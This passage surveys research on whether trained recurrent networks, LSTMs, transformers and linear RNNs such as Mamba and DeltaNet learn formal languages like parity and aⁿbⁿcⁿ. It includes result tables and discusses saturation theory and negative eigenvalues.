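These theorems establish what networks can compute with suitable weights, but not whether training finds those weights. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues tested networks on tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, using strings longer than those in training. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues object that those networks turned one string into another, whereas the hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings. They therefore trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers on 18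 languages, to accept strings in each language and reject others.

Each network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters, and learned from 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols. The test strings had up to 500 symbols. Half of the rejected strings were random, and the other half were made by changing accepted strings, usually in a few places. In the table, the first number is the mean accuracy of ten networks trained with the best of four objectives. The second is the best result among 40 networks. For those 40 networks, the researchers also used strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop training and which version to keep.

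| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| arithmetic modulo 5 | 0.69 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| more 1s than 0s | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| a string, a marker and its reversal | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
| digits, a marker and the same digits sorted | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.83 |

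The saturated theory predicts some of these results. Parity and modular arithmetic are regular, and both recurrent networks could learn them perfectly. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s takes a counter, and of the two, only the LSTM did this perfectly. But sorting digits also depends on counting them, and the simple recurrent network beat the LSTM by a wide margin on that task. Both networks can represent parity, but the simple network's accuracy on it varied greatly between runs. A score of 0.95 on reversal does not mean that a network has found a substitute for a stack, since many of the rejected strings look nothing like the accepted ones.

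Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, deliberately varied the strings that the networks had to reject. They trained LSTMs and second-order networks with a single recurrent layer on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. In some networks, they trained only the output layer and left the recurrent weights random. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent over ten runs for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

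| Rejected strings | LSTM | LSTM, output layer only | Second-order | Second-order, output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 99.3 | 93.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| up to a quarter of the symbols edited | 90.2 | 78.6 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| right form, slightly wrong counts | 74.4 | 74.5 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

An LSTM with random recurrent weights reached 93% accuracy at telling valid strings from random ones, so that test requires almost no counting. When the invalid strings had slightly wrong counts, training the recurrent weights did not improve the LSTM's average accuracy. The best trained LSTM reached 87.5%, but the standard deviation between runs was 13 points. Second-order networks, which in theory cannot count without limit, did better on average and varied less between runs.

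Dave and colleagues give two reasons for the LSTM's failures. The first is that the output layer reads tanh(c) instead of the cell value c. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(c) rounds to 1 once c reaches about 9, so c = 10 and c = 11 give the same value. That should do little harm here, because the network only needs to distinguish zero from other values, and tanh(1) is already 0.76. The second, more serious reason is that in an LSTM trained on balanced brackets, the cell moved steadily while the network read opening brackets but lost the count when a closing one arrived.

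The training strings may explain much of this. Only 13 strings of aⁿbⁿcⁿ have at most 40 symbols, those from n = 1 to n = 13, while the test goes up to n = 166. A cell can be fairly inaccurate and still classify those 13 correctly. The LSTMs of Weiss and colleagues were trained on n up to 50 and scored 98.6% on a similar test of nearly correct counts.

Results on brackets were mixed. When the rejected examples were edited strings, the LSTM averaged 82.9% on one kind of bracket and the second-order network 80.6%. With six kinds, the LSTM averaged 87.3% and the second-order network 98.4%.

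### How well saturation describes a trained network

Merrill's own experiments include a clear exception to his theory. He trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿc with n from 5 to 1,000, and tested them with n from 2,000 to 2,200. The simple recurrent, GRU and LSTM networks all predicted the final c every time and got at least 99.9% of all symbols right. Saturated simple recurrent and GRU networks have finitely many states and could not do this, so the trained ones must have used small differences in the hidden state, as the oscillating counters of the 1990s did.

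Merrill then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the stored state at every step. The LSTM still scored 99.9%, but the simple network fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%, although both got every c right. A network that predicts c after every b would score about the same. The noise affected these two networks so much because 2,200 counts spread evenly between −1 and 1 lie only 0.0009 apart.

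The LSTM's counts are a whole step apart, but if the noise stayed on during the test, it cannot have counted exactly either. Independent errors of 0.1 per symbol add up to about 6.5 over 4,200 symbols. A 99.9% score allows about four wrong predictions in a string of that length, so it is compatible with an approximate count.

Saturation therefore predicts what a network can do when it is trained with noise. It also does so when a network is trained for a long time on a regular language, during which its hidden states merge. The same may be true of networks trained on natural text. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reports that the gates in LSTM language models cluster tightly around discrete values, and repeats Merrill's conjecture that the saturated network captures the behaviour that is most stable or easiest to learn.

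Saturation is an idealization for any network that counts, and the string length up to which it holds depends on how close the gates are to 0 and 1. With a forget gate of 0.99, a stored value decays by 1% per step, as it would on a line attractor with eigenvalue 0.99. An LSTM with such a gate may therefore match its saturated version on sentences but differ from it on whole documents.

### Parity in linear recurrent networks

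Many recent language models use recurrent layers without a squashing function on the state, because hardware can process such layers in parallel along a text. The next state is a linear function of the old one, with coefficients that depend on the current symbol:

h → a·h + b

For such a network, parity is harder than for the tanh networks of 1990. Suppose it reads a string of 1s. If a is not 1, the state after k symbols is

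hₖ = h* + aᵏ(h₀ − h*), with h* = b/(1 − a)

If a is between 0 and 1, hₖ approaches h* from one side and, with limited precision, soon stops changing. If a is 1, the state moves by b at each step, and if a is larger, the state diverges. The state does not alternate in any of these cases, so on long strings the output cannot alternate as parity requires. With a = 1, the network could count the 1s and use the output layer to determine whether the count is even, but the count grows without limit and the output layer would have to learn a function that switches at every whole number.

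A negative a solves the problem. If a symbol 1 sets a = −1 and b = 1, and a symbol 0 sets a = 1 and b = 0, then a state starting at h₀ = 0 switches between 0 and 1 at each 1 and stays unchanged at each 0. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a linear recurrent network with a fixed number of layers and finite precision can solve parity at all lengths only if some layer's state matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Sarrof and colleagues had proved this earlier for diagonal matrices. In Mamba and DeltaNet, two widely used designs, all the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1.

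Grazzi and colleagues changed the formulas so that eigenvalues can range from −1 to 1, which requires no extra computation. In Mamba, they replaced a gate value s with 2s − 1. They trained the models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The scores are the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
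|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Mamba's low score on modular arithmetic also follows from the theory. Counting modulo 3 requires a state that cycles through three values, and a real number repeatedly multiplied by a fixed factor can cycle through at most two. A rotation by 120 degrees works, but it requires two dimensions and a matrix that mixes them. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so they cannot perform this rotation. DeltaNet's modified matrices can be reflections, and the product of two reflections is a rotation. Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks whose state matrices are products of enough such matrices can recognize every regular language, though the number of layers in the construction may grow exponentially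 with the number of automaton states.

The parity solution works at all lengths only if a is exactly −1, which requires a fully saturated gate (s = 0). At a = −0.99 the two states move closer together with every 1, from 1 apart at the start to about 0.08 after 256 symbols, much as they did in Pollack's network before its sudden improvement. Even a saturated gate does not correct errors in the state. A linear map with a = −1 keeps every error at full size, and no linear map has two separate attractors that could keep "even" and "odd" stable. The linear network matches the automaton's transition table exactly but fails the robustness condition in Casey's theorem. If the error per step is at most 10⁻⁷, though, it would take at least five million symbols for the errors to add up to half the distance between the states.

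Allowing negative eigenvalues did not disrupt language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and those with negative eigenvalues did slightly worse on general text but better on code and mathematics.
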